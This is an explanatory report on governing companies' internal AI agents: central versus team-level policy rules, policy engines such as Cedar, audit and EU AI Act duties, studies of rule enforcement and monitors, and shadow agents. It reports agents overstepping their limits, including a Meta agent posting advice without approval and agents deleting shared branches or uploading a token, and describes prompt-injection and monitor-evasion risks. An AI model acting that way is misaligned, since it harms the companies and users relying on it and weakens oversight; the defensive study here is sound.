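An invented example shows how differences between teams favor local choice and spillovers favor a uniform rule. The shop's support team wants its agent to keep customers' messages for 90 days, and the payments team wants 50. But old messages make a leak worse, and a leak harms the whole shop. Suppose each team would keep messages for *c* fewer days if it took this harm into account. The best limits for the company would then be 90 − *c* and 50 − *c*, so teams choosing for themselves would each be *c* days off. A central group that understood the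 risk but had to choose one number would set 70 − *c*, which is 20 days off for each team. Local choice is therefore better when *c* is under 20, and a uniform rule is better when it is over 20.

Under AWS's test, any agent that could harm another unit goes to the council, however small the harm. By Oates's reasoning, the company should weigh the size of the spillover against how much local needs differ. This works better rule by rule than agent by agent. For the refunds agent, a leak would have large spillover and the teams' needs for customer data are fairly similar, so a central rule on data makes sense. The wording of an apology has almost no spillover, so the payments team can decide it.

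The assumption of uniformity matters most for software. A policy engine can store a separate limit for each team as easily as one limit for all. If *c* were 30, the central group could set 60 days for support and 20 for payments and do better than both alternatives. But it would need to know that the teams' own figures were 90 and 50, which it could learn only by asking them. A team that expects a cut has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

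### When teams can coordinate by themselves

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied this incentive to exaggerate. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that large firms need a managerial hierarchy to coordinate their parts. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, thought managers of largely independent divisions could coordinate by talking to one another, and in 1923 he set up a committee where their engineers could do so. The three economists wanted to know when Chandler would be right and when Sloan would be.

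In their model, a company has two divisions, and somebody must make one decision for each. Division 1 earns

K − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Here K is a fixed amount, d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' decisions, and θ₁ is the decision that would suit division 1's local conditions. Division 1's profit falls as d₁ moves away from θ₁ and as the two decisions move apart. The number δ sets how much coordination matters. Division 2's profit has the same form.

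IMDA's example of two conflicting agents roughly fits this pattern. The support team wants its agent to offer refunds of up to €90 without question, while the fraud team wants its agent to block anything over €50. If the thresholds differ, one agent promises refunds that the other blocks. With δ = 1, a headquarters that knew both figures and wanted the highest total profit would set the thresholds at €74 and €66. Each threshold is 60% of the team's own figure plus 40% of the other's. The support team, which cares more about its own results, can raise its threshold by €3 by overstating its figure by €5. As δ rises, headquarters gives less weight to the difference between the teams, and each has more reason to exaggerate.

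When the two managers talk to each other and then make their own decisions, a greater need for coordination instead improves their communication. Each loses more from a mismatch, so each listens more carefully and has less to gain by misleading the other. Alonso and colleagues show that managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the difference shrinks toward zero as coordination becomes more important. When the divisions are alike and their managers' interests are close enough, local decisions give better results however much coordination matters. This also holds for divisions of different sizes if the difference isn't too large.

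The model assumes that headquarters is unbiased, that managers know their local conditions, and that nobody can verify or penalize what they say. It also assumes that the company can fix in advance who decides, but not how that person will use what the managers say. This last assumption fits a policy library poorly, because a published rule such as "the limit is the product's usual price" fixes in advance how the company will use a fact the team supplies. Alonso and colleagues note that in standard models where companies can make such commitments, central control is never worse than local control. But a security team that can change the limit whenever it likes has committed to very little, so the argument for central control is stronger when the rule is harder to change.

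The model also leaves out much of what a security team worries about. In it, divisions harm each other only through mismatches, so it omits harms such as a leak of customer records. It also doesn't cover a payments team that has never heard of prompt injection and so has nothing to report. It is most useful for conflicts like the one over refund thresholds, where a meeting between the two teams may work better than a council ruling.

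The same economists' later paper, *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015), points the other way. It shows that a centralized company can adapt better to local conditions than a decentralized one, even when local managers know more and have almost no conflict of interest. Neither paper tests its results on real companies' agents. Together, they give good reason to doubt the common assumptions that coordination always needs central control and that local knowledge always needs local control.

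### Combining two sets of rules

Once a company has divided the decisions, its software must combine the resulting rules. A common method allows an action only when three conditions hold:

1. A local rule permits it.
2. It lies within the company's ceiling, the most that any team may permit.
3. No rule forbids it.

The invented shop also has a European branch, which pays refunds in euros. Its payments team permits the refunds agent to pay up to €500, but the company requires a person's approval for anything above €200. The simplest way to combine such rules is to rank the engine's three possible answers from strict to lenient (refuse, ask, allow) and take the strictest answer that any rule gives.

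| Refund | Payments team's rule | Company's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | Allow | Allow | Automatic |
| €200 | Allow | Allow | Automatic |
| €350 | Allow | Ask | A person must approve |
| €500 | Allow | Ask | A person must approve |
| €600 | Refuse | Ask | Refused |

The agent issues refunds of up to €200 automatically, needs approval for those above €200 and up to €500, and refuses larger ones. A €600 request doesn't go to a reviewer, because the team's own rule doesn't allow the agent to pay that much, even with approval. The agent can still pass the complaint to an employee, who may pay the refund if the rules for staff allow it.

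A prohibition applies regardless of the amount. If the company forbids refunds to any card except the one that paid, the engine blocks even a €40 refund to another card. Similarly, in Cedar, one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules.

Because the strictest answer applies, the order of the rules makes no difference, and adding another such rule can only leave the result unchanged or make it stricter. The payments team can lower its limit to €100 without asking anyone. If it raises the limit to €5,000, refunds above €500 will start to reach a person, but none above €200 will become automatic. The security team can therefore be sure its own ceiling holds without reading every team's rules.

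Rules also accumulate, because every group can add a restriction but none can cancel another's. After a few years, the agent may need approval for almost everything. The engine should therefore report which rule decided each case. If the €200 rule sends 400 refunds a week to a person who approves all of them, the company should probably raise the limit or check whether that person is reading the requests.

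The company also has to decide who approves requests. If a colleague in the payments team can approve a €350 refund, the rule guards against the agent's mistakes but not against the team's wish to settle complaints quickly. If the finance department must approve it, customers wait longer. A rule that returns "ask" also needs to specify who may answer and what happens if nobody does. The system could refuse the request after a day, which is safer for the company, or pass it to someone else, which is kinder to the customer.

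### A precedent in cloud computing

AWS customers already combine central and local rules in this way. A large company usually has many AWS accounts, perhaps one for each team, and an administrator in each account grants permissions. Since 2017, the company has also been able to set service control policies, which limit what anyone in those accounts can do.

A service control policy limits which actions are allowed but grants no permissions itself. If the company's policy allows servers only in Ireland and Germany, a developer can't start one in Brazil, even if an administrator has given them permission to start servers anywhere. The developer also can't start one in Ireland without the administrator's permission. Both the policy and the administrator's permissions must allow an action, and an explicit denial in either overrides every permission.

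Companies can arrange their accounts in nested groups and attach policies at each level. A request must be within the limits set at every level above the account. In the shop, the company could set one limit, the European branch a stricter one, and the payments team its own permissions, but neither the branch nor the team could override a limit set above it.

Service control policies don't apply to the organization's management account, so they don't restrict people who can log in there. A company that takes the same approach with agents should check whether the platform team's own agents go through the gateway. Service control policies can also only allow or deny, so a company that wants an "ask" option has to build it.

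The engine can't resolve some conflicts by choosing the stricter rule, because neither rule is stricter. For example, a security rule might require the shop to keep an agent's logs for a year, while a privacy rule requires it to delete customers' details after 90 days. Somebody has to settle the conflict, perhaps by deleting the customers' details from the logs after 90 days and keeping the rest for the year.

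### Exceptions

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a washing machine in January, and the European payments team expects hundreds of valid claims of about €320 each. Every claim would need approval because it exceeds the company's €200 limit. The payments team can't raise that limit with a local rule, since local rules can only add restrictions. Someone has to change the company's rule or make an exception to it.

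The person responsible for a rule should grant exceptions to it. Here that would be the finance director or a deputy, not the payments manager, whose team benefits, or the platform engineer, who can edit the file. AWS's framework has no procedure for exceptions, but its boundary test suggests that a unit's governance lead could grant exceptions to the unit's own rules, while the council would have to approve any that could affect other people.

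A good exception covers only the cases that need it. This one could apply only to the refunds agent, for amounts up to €350 on the recalled model, until 31 January. The security team can write it into the company's rule as a condition, so that it goes through the same tests as any other change. Companies already do something similar with service control policies when they exempt one named role from a restriction that applies to everyone else.

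The engine can check the end date on every call, so nobody has to remember to end the exception. On 1 February, a €320 refund will need approval again, which is inconvenient but harmless. An exception to an outright prohibition ends more abruptly, because the agent starts refusing requests it accepted the day before. The owner should get a warning a week earlier. A renewal should require a new decision, and after two or three renewals the company should consider changing the rule instead.

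Emergencies need a faster way to approve exceptions. An on-call engineer might be able to grant one for a few hours, provided that someone else requested it and the rule's owner hears about it immediately. Otherwise, people are likely to keep a spare administrator password for emergencies, and nobody else will know when they use it.

The payments team, the security team and the auditors should be able to see the exception, along with who requested it, who granted it, why, and how many refunds have used it. Support staff also need to know about it, or they will tell customers that approval takes two days. But the list of exceptions also shows where controls are weakest, and an employee who knew that refunds of €350 went through unchecked until the end of the month could exploit that. A company could let everyone see that an exception exists and show the exact limits only to people who need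 them.

### The Three Lines Model

If the finance director grants exceptions and the security team reports on them, someone independent of both should check their work. Auditors have a standard description of this arrangement, called the "three lines". According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*, Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The current version is dated 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

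*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarizes the role of each line. Managers and operational staff, the first line, own the risks and run the controls. Specialists in the second line give advice, monitor the work and challenge it. Internal auditors, the third line, independently judge whether these arrangements work, make no management decisions and report to the board.

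In the shop, the payments team is in the first line because it owns the refunds agent and is responsible for its mistakes. A risk specialist who questions the €500 limit is in the second line. An internal auditor might pick 50 refunds above €200 from the logs, check that each has a genuine approval, and then look for exceptions that remain in force after the reasons for them have ended. The auditor should not write the refund rule, because they would later be auditing their own work.

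The security team is harder to place. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the new version, Marks points out that information security staff design and run controls, which is first-line work, and also advise and challenge others, which is second-line work. A security team that maintains the central policy library does both. It would be the wrong group to judge the library's quality, just as the payments team is the wrong group to give the only verdict on its own agent.

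Marks doubts that the model changes any decision a board would make. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, finds the 2026 version little different from the one before. An IBM white paper, by contrast, argues that agents in finance need no new system of governance, only stricter and more continuous use of the existing three lines. For internal agents, the model's most practical contribution is probably the third line, since Microsoft's matrix and AWS's table mostly divide work between the first two. Auditing doesn't have to be purely central. *Unpicking the three lines*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Unilever has local audit teams as its third line and a corporate audit team as a fourth.

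### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds legal duties for some agents. It calls an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer, and most of a deployer's duties concern systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, assigning work based on people's behaviour or traits, and judging whether someone is creditworthy. The refunds agent is probably not covered by this list, but an agent that assigns warehouse shifts based on how fast staff worked last month probably is.

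For that agent, the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the shop would have to do:

- Use the system according to its instructions, and watch how it works.
- Give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
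- Tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.
- Suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents immediately.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. A system already in service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Companies change their agents often, and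 it is unclear whether a new model or an added tool would count as a significant change.

Even deployers of ordinary agents must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original duty was stricter and required them to ensure that understanding. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

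A company that builds its own high-risk agent may have heavier duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the Act's definition of a provider includes an organization that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. The shop could therefore be both provider and deployer of its shift-planning agent, and would then have to write the instructions for use as well as follow them.

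Article 26 of the Act expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources for human oversight, so they can use central control, local control or both. But overseers must have both competence and authority, which is hard to achieve with central or local control alone. A warehouse supervisor may see that the agent keeps giving the worst shifts to a man with a bad back but have no power to stop it, while a central group with that power may never notice. The company could meet the requirement by giving the supervisor a way to suspend the agent, or by adding someone who understands shifts to the central group.

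## Can written rules say what an agent must not do?

A policy engine can protect the warehouse worker with the bad back only if somebody has already written a rule that covers his shifts. The case for a central policy library therefore depends on people being able to describe, in advance and in code, most of the harm an agent might do. Many supporters of per-team review doubt that they can.

### Three kinds of rule

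Rules for the refunds agent differ in how much information the engine needs to apply them. A single-action rule, such as the $200 limit, requires only the proposed tool call and perhaps a stored record. A history rule also requires information about what the agent has already done or read. A judgement rule requires somebody to form an opinion about the case.

| Rule for the refunds agent | Kind | What it takes to apply it |
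|---|---|---|
| A refund over $200 needs approval | Single action | The amount in the tool call |
| Refunds go only to the card that paid | Single action | The call and the order record |
| Refunds on one order that total over $200 need approval | History | Earlier refunds on that order |
| No outside email after reading restricted data | History | Everything the agent has read |
| Promise nothing that the returns policy doesn't offer | Judgement | The meaning of the agent's email |
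| Treat the customer fairly | Judgement | An opinion about the whole case |

Kaptein and colleagues designed their framework largely for history rules, which are harder to write than they look. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, express one in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Adapted to the shop, their rule about outside email looks like this:

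```
secret(E)  :- restricted_record(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).

tainted(E) :- outside_text(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).

deny(A)    :- outside_email(A), secret(A), tainted(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". E and F stand for events, such as a message, a tool call or its result. The first line labels a restricted record as secret. The second gives the same label to any event that depends on a secret one, so the label can pass from a record to a summary, then to a draft and an email. The next two lines use another label to trace text from outside the company, which might contain a prompt injection. The last line blocks any outside email that has both labels.

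This rule would also stop the refunds agent from doing its job, because every complaint is outside text, every order record is restricted, and every customer has an outside address. The engine would block the email telling the customer with the cracked kettle that her money is on its way. The rule needs an exception for emails that go to the customer whose record the agent read and that draw on no other record. Anyone on the payments team would see the problem at once. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the rules express what people want, so their guarantees do not cover this kind of mistake.

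### How many rules a computer can check

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the instructions that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents and found 1,361 rules. Models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. For 29% of the rules, a single event, such as one command, was enough to tell whether an agent had followed the rule. Another 16% depended on earlier events, and 38% depended on the contents of files, often the style of the code. The remaining 17% concerned only meaning or how the agent should behave, such as explaining its reasoning before making a change.

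A computer could therefore check 83% of the rules in principle, but only about a quarter of those named every command and file that an engine would need. For example, an engine can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" unless the rule specifies which command runs the tests. So a central group could have copied only about 22% of all the rules into its library without asking anyone what they meant. Among the rules that depended on earlier events, 95% lacked such details. A team could record some of the missing details once, such as the name of its test command, but others depend on what the user has just asked for.

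Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent fill in the details, since it has already read the project. Their software enforces the resulting rules in the operating system, where it can also catch a forbidden command hidden in a script. The agent can add rules but can't weaken any that were loaded before it started. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, using rules written by a model and loaded beforehand, the software prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour. It slowed agents' ordinary work by 1.9%. Rules that an agent writes while working offer less protection, because an attacker who controls the agent can make it write lax ones.

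Coding agents are unusual, so a count for other kinds of agent is also useful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the requirements for three simulated agents that handle airline bookings, a car's voice commands and medical records. Code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records, a total of 93 out of 126 (74%). Of those 93 requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it.

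The rest concerned tone, made-up information, the order of an agent's questions, and common sense. One airline rule told the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could make this rule enforceable by blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A customer who asked for "something towards the hotel" would then get nothing. Whoever rewrites the rule has to decide whether certain enforcement justifies denying compensation to such customers.

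Enforcement also depends on local knowledge. Hong and colleagues left ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements uncoded because coding them required medical expertise, such as knowing which units suit which drug. The code would have been easy to write once a specialist had supplied those details. A model drafted the medical requirements, so hospitals' real rules may differ.

Many organizations may not yet have checkable rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 published tests of agent safety and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave it only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

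### Turning instructions into Cedar rules

Someone still has to translate the enforceable rules into code, which is a lot of work for a company with 1,500 agents. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had AI models do it. All three work at Sondera, which publishes the software that enforces the resulting rules. Their method has five steps:

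1. Ordinary software reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the tools and types of data that a rule may mention.
2. A model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policies, and drafts rules in Cedar.
3. A program called the hard critic looks for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, rules with no effect and rules that contradict one another. It returns any errors to the first model, which can try again up to three times.
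4. A smaller model, the soft critic, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text and sends back its comments.
5. Once a draft passes both critics, a policy engine applies the rules without using a model.

The hard critic can verify that a rule is well formed, but not that it means what its author intended. The soft critic checks the meaning, and it can be wrong.

Mondl and colleagues tested the method in one domain, using the 88 medical requirements from the study by Hong and colleagues. They replayed recordings of agents at work and counted the runs that the Cedar rules would have blocked. In ordinary tasks carried out under Hong's own checks, the rules would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. In tasks designed to provoke violations, they would have blocked all 32 such runs.

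Mondl and colleagues treat these blocks as violations that Hong's narrower checks missed. But a rule that refused every change would have scored 86 out of 86. They did not measure how many blocked changes were legitimate or compare the rules with a correct translation, so the study gives no accuracy figure.

Their own appendix helps to explain the high numbers. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before changing a record. A live agent could ask for confirmation and try again, which a recording cannot do, so many of these blocks might have cost only a few seconds. Other rules look too strict or too crude:

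- The written policy told the agent to stop after a tool error, report it and not guess. The Cedar version blocks further tool calls while the last result is an error, so an agent that mistyped a date might be unable to correct it.
- One rule refuses an urgent order unless the user asked for urgency, while another refuses any order with a stated priority that isn't urgent. A routine order can therefore pass only if the agent leaves the priority blank. A check for contradictions would probably miss this, because an urgent order that the user requested satisfies both rules.
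- Before a prescription, the user must confirm that somebody has checked for allergies. The software looks for a pattern of words such as "checked", "reviewed" or "none" in the user's earlier messages.

The rule that every stated priority must be urgent came from Hong's server code, not from the written policy. Mondl and colleagues had another model transcribe that code into Cedar so they could compare the two approaches fairly. Of the 39 prohibitions in the published files, 19 cite the written policy and 20 cite the server code. One Cedar rule can cover several requirements, but Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the 88 requirements their rules cover. This makes it hard to assess the claim that the rules cover substantially more than Hong's 23 hand-coded ones.

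Cedar also has no memory of earlier tool calls. For rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session, separate software has to read the session and give the engine simple facts, such as whether the user has confirmed. Mondl and colleagues left out most rules that require judgement, including those about clinical reasoning and refusing misuse. They warn that developers may turn protection off altogether if the rules get in their way too often.

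*NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar translator for airline and retail agents and compares its rules with hand-written ones. On 50 airline tasks, agents passed 47.6% of attempts with the translated rules and 42.8% with the hand-written ones. With so few tasks, the difference does not show which rules were better. The translator found rules in six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. A company that relied on it would need someone to read the other sections.

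### What happens when software enforces the rules

Hong and colleagues ran their three agents with the rules in their instructions, and then again with code enforcing the rules it could. Agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs without the code and in none with it, but the zero was guaranteed because the same code defined the violations and blocked them. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, which is the more useful finding. The car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, though some of the other gains were too small to rule out chance. When the code blocked a call, it returned a reason, and the agent could then try something permitted. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules without the code.

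*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rules that depend on several steps. It uses a model to translate each written rule into logic, which an ordinary program then checks against the agent's steps. In a test on 152 recorded runs of agents doing office, operations and engineering work, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 runs that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 that did not. Of two earlier systems that mostly judge each call separately, AgentSpec caught 34 violations and Progent caught 40. Progent also flagged 47 harmless runs, because it permits only what the policy lists, and few policies list every safe command.

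VIGIL added an average of 4.38 seconds per run, of which translation took 4.05 seconds and the check took 0.27 seconds. A company could avoid most of the translation time by translating each rule once and storing the result.

Li and colleagues explain two of the errors. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL had access only to the command that started the script. In one false alarm, the translation had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

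False alarms would matter more in a real company, where far fewer than half of all runs are likely to break a rule. If one run in 100 did, VIGIL would catch about 96 of the 100 violations in 10,000 runs and wrongly flag about 990 harmless runs. More than nine in ten alerts would be false, and a tenth of the shop's honest customers would have to wait. The $200 limit doesn't have this problem because checking it only requires comparing two numbers, with no interpretation, although the limit itself may be badly chosen.

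Li and colleagues also used VIGIL to check 216 agent runs that used skills (reusable instructions) published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. Of its 44 alerts, 34 were real violations. One involved a set of skills for fuzzing (testing a program by feeding it unexpected input). Several of the skills said to turn off a memory limit, each using a different name for it. The agent didn't do so, which meant its tests could have missed crashes. Li and colleagues caught this with a rule that covered all the skills together. This is a good argument for a central library, because the author of a single skill isn't responsible for how it works with the others, although whoever writes the joint rule still needs to understand fuzzing.

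*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes an engine that also checks for required evidence, such as an approved change ticket, before allowing an action. In tests on 60,000 artificial cases from five fields, including healthcare and finance, the engine never allowed an action that it should have stopped. A decision took about 10 milliseconds in a test of the running service. These results show that the software does what its designers intended, but they are weak evidence that the rules were right, because the designers based the correct answers on the same principles as the engine.

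Other results are less favourable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports no significant effect from the enforcement checks it measured on tau2-bench, the source of Hong and colleagues' airline tasks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules, the kind a company might apply to every agent, flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

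None of these tests resembles a company with hundreds of different agents. Mondl and colleagues covered one domain, *NOMOS* two, Hong and colleagues three, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues five invented ones. The main VIGIL test covered a wider range of work, but most of its rules came from each skill's documentation. It is therefore better evidence that software can enforce local rules than that one group could write rules for everyone.

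### The agent that gave advice at Meta

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta contributed to a serious security incident without changing any system itself. The Information, which broke the story, based its report on internal messages and an incident report. It and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describe this sequence:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
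2. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer should have seen it.
4. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. Employees were then able to see company and user data that they had no permission to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours.

Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. The exposure lasted over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

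A single-action rule requiring approval for forum posts could have stopped step 3, because a gateway could have held the post until the engineer agreed. But the engineer might have approved it without checking the advice, or read the answer and passed it on by hand. According to The Verge, it isn't clear whether the engineer planned to post the answer.

No simple rule could have stopped the bad advice at step 4, because an engine can't determine from the form of an answer whether it is correct. The company could forbid agents to give technical advice, but employees use the agent to get that advice.

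The damage occurred at step 5, where a different rule might have helped. Meta could have required the data's owner to approve any change that opened user data to more employees, whoever proposed it. But an employee made the change, so a library that covered only agents' tool calls would not have covered it. The published reports don't describe the change, so it is impossible to know whether such a rule would have worked.

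In Meta's account, the person who followed the advice was responsible. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent only answered a question, and that the employee knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better "or did other checks". Clayton also said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

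A person could have posted the same bad advice. But Meta's account also implies that limiting an agent's permissions is not enough. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no special access: "It just needed a human to trust its output."

### Leaving judgement to a model or a person

Supporters of a central library may reply that the engine can send difficult cases to a second AI model, which reads the written policy and gives a verdict.

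Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged the cases independently, agreed on every one, and would have allowed 80 of the actions. The policy engines Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar each sent 30 of those 80 to a person for review, as did VeriWeave. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, agreed with the two people on 97% of the 150 cases and, like the engines, allowed nothing they would have stopped. The engines did worse because their rules were too cautious, which better rules could fix. The model took 1.34 seconds per decision, while OPA and Cedar each took less than a hundredth of a second.

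In the VIGIL study, however, Claude Opus 4.6 read each complete run and missed 24 of the 72 violations, though newer models may do better. Opus raised only five false alarms, fewer than VIGIL. Models may be good at recognizing reasonable requests but less reliable at noticing that an agent skipped a step.

The automated check that Anthropic built into Claude Code is a second model of this kind. Mistakes that Anthropic logged from its own agents show why rules alone might not be enough. One agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, one uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one tried to alter the structure of a live database. A rule could require approval for any change to a live database. But engineers delete old branches all the time, and whether an engineer meant these branches depends on how one reads the request.

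The hidden instruction that deceived the refunds agent might also deceive a second model that reads the same complaint. Mondl and colleagues point out that a fixed rule applies whatever an attacker writes. The shop could therefore let a model judge whether a refund is fair, but enforce the $200 limit regardless of its verdict. It would also have to tell the model what "fair" means, for instance whether a loyal customer deserves an extra week to return a kettle.

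Someone who understands refunds has to answer that question and decide any case the engine sends to a person. Such requests must be rare, because people approve almost everything when software asks them too often. A central group can require these reviews and check that they happen, but the payments team will usually be better at deciding the cases. The more that preventing serious harm depends on judgement, the more the company needs reviewers in its product teams.

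### Evidence that would settle the question

Zheng and colleagues and Hong and colleagues counted rules, but a company needs to know how much harm enforcing them prevents. Code might enforce 74% of an agent's rules and still prevent only a small part of the damage if the worst mistakes fall under the other 26%.

A better test would cover a year of incidents and near misses from all of a company's agents, including cases like Meta's in which a person took the final step. The company would freeze its central library at the start of the year so that nobody could add a rule in hindsight. At the end, people who had not written the rules would work out which incidents the library stopped or would have stopped, and how much damage each incident did or could have done. They would also replay a large sample of harmless runs to count the legitimate actions that the rules blocked.

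One company might not have enough incidents to estimate precisely how often the rules work. If the rules stopped 40 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Several companies could pool their records, which would also show whether the same rules work for different kinds of agent. Incident records would still omit harm that nobody reported, such as when a customer gave up after an unfair refusal, so reviewers would also have to read some ordinary cases.

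The company could measure the effect on live work by introducing the rules to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their losses and delays with those of the teams still waiting. No company appears to have published a test like this. The results would strongly support central rules if the library prevented most of the damage across dozens of dissimilar agents and delayed only a few in every hundred legitimate actions. If most of the losses came from actions that every rule allowed, such as refusing to refund a toaster that was "dead on arrival", the company would do better to spend its money on reviewers who understand the work.

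## Do agents escape oversight? Lessons from shadow IT and microservices

Rules and reviews protect a company only from the agents they cover. Suppose a payments engineer at the invented shop spends an afternoon building an agent that checks the courier's website and refunds each customer once the courier has collected the broken kettle. The engineer gives the agent the payment system's password, so its refunds bypass the gateway and the $200 limit. The agent saves the engineer's team two hours a day, but nobody enters it in the agent registry, so the security team doesn't know it exists.

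Companies have lost track of their own technology before. Employees bought or built software the IT department didn't know about, and engineers split large programs into so many small ones that nobody could follow how they fitted together. Both problems have been documented for longer than shadow agents have.

### Why employees go around the IT department

Shadow IT is technology that employees adopt for work without the IT department's approval, such as a private file-sharing account or a database that someone in sales built. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic studies of shadow IT and of systems that departments openly run for themselves. In one of those studies, 80% of employees used software that IT had not approved.

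The two most common explanations for shadow IT, each in 41% of the studies, were that official systems did not meet employees' needs and that IT departments and the rest of the business did not understand each other. Employees' ambition and their colleagues' example appeared in 30%, and slow IT departments in 21%. These percentages measure how many studies mention a cause, not how much shadow IT it produces. Most of the studies were qualitative, and only 16 were purely quantitative.

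One study in the review found that 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. But in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (2026), 22 educators who knew their institution's policy admitted to breaking it. All the administrators in that study were generally aware that instructors used unapproved tools, and one called this a governance problem more than an IT problem. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) cites earlier research in which distrust of IT staff was one of the main reasons people adopted unapproved software.

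Shadow IT often helps the people who use it. A third of the studies that Klotz and colleagues reviewed mention higher productivity, and a quarter mention innovation. At one company, employees built a web platform that helped sales staff and engineers produce construction drawings, schedule orders and calculate prices. The drawbacks include weaker security, data that don't match the official records, and dependence on whoever built the system. For example, the shop's courier agent may stop working a month after its author leaves, and nobody else will know how to fix it.

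People outside IT may also worry less about the risks. In another study in the review, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of ten business managers did.

### Whether bans or better tools reduce it

Klotz and colleagues doubt that complete bans are sensible. They cite evidence that bans may have limited effects, that employees can get around monitoring, and that a ban can discourage useful ideas, though they accept that one may be reasonable for critical processes or in highly regulated businesses. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite a mathematical model in which banning employees' own AI tools left almost as much risk as the baseline approach. That result depends on the model's assumptions and was not observed in a real ban.

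An alternative is to give people better official tools, which is also the main idea behind a shared platform. Several studies in the review support this approach. However, Haag and colleagues found that users of shadow systems considered the official system just as useful as non-users did, and concluded that improving it would probably not stop people from using shadow systems.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it doesn't show what would happen if a company improved its tools. But it does suggest that some people use shadow systems for reasons other than dissatisfaction with the official one. The payments engineer may like the shop's platform and use it for the refunds agent, but still run the courier agent outside it.

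### Does slow approval create shadow agents?

Critics of central control often say that slow approval drives people to build agents in secret. Cybersecurity agencies make a similar argument about shadow IT. *Shadow IT*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists slow or ineffective request processes among the common causes. *Managing unsanctioned IT*, from New Zealand's NCSC, also warns that people may find their own solutions if approval takes too long. In September 2026, the British agency extended the argument to AI. It expects staff to keep adopting AI services faster than employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

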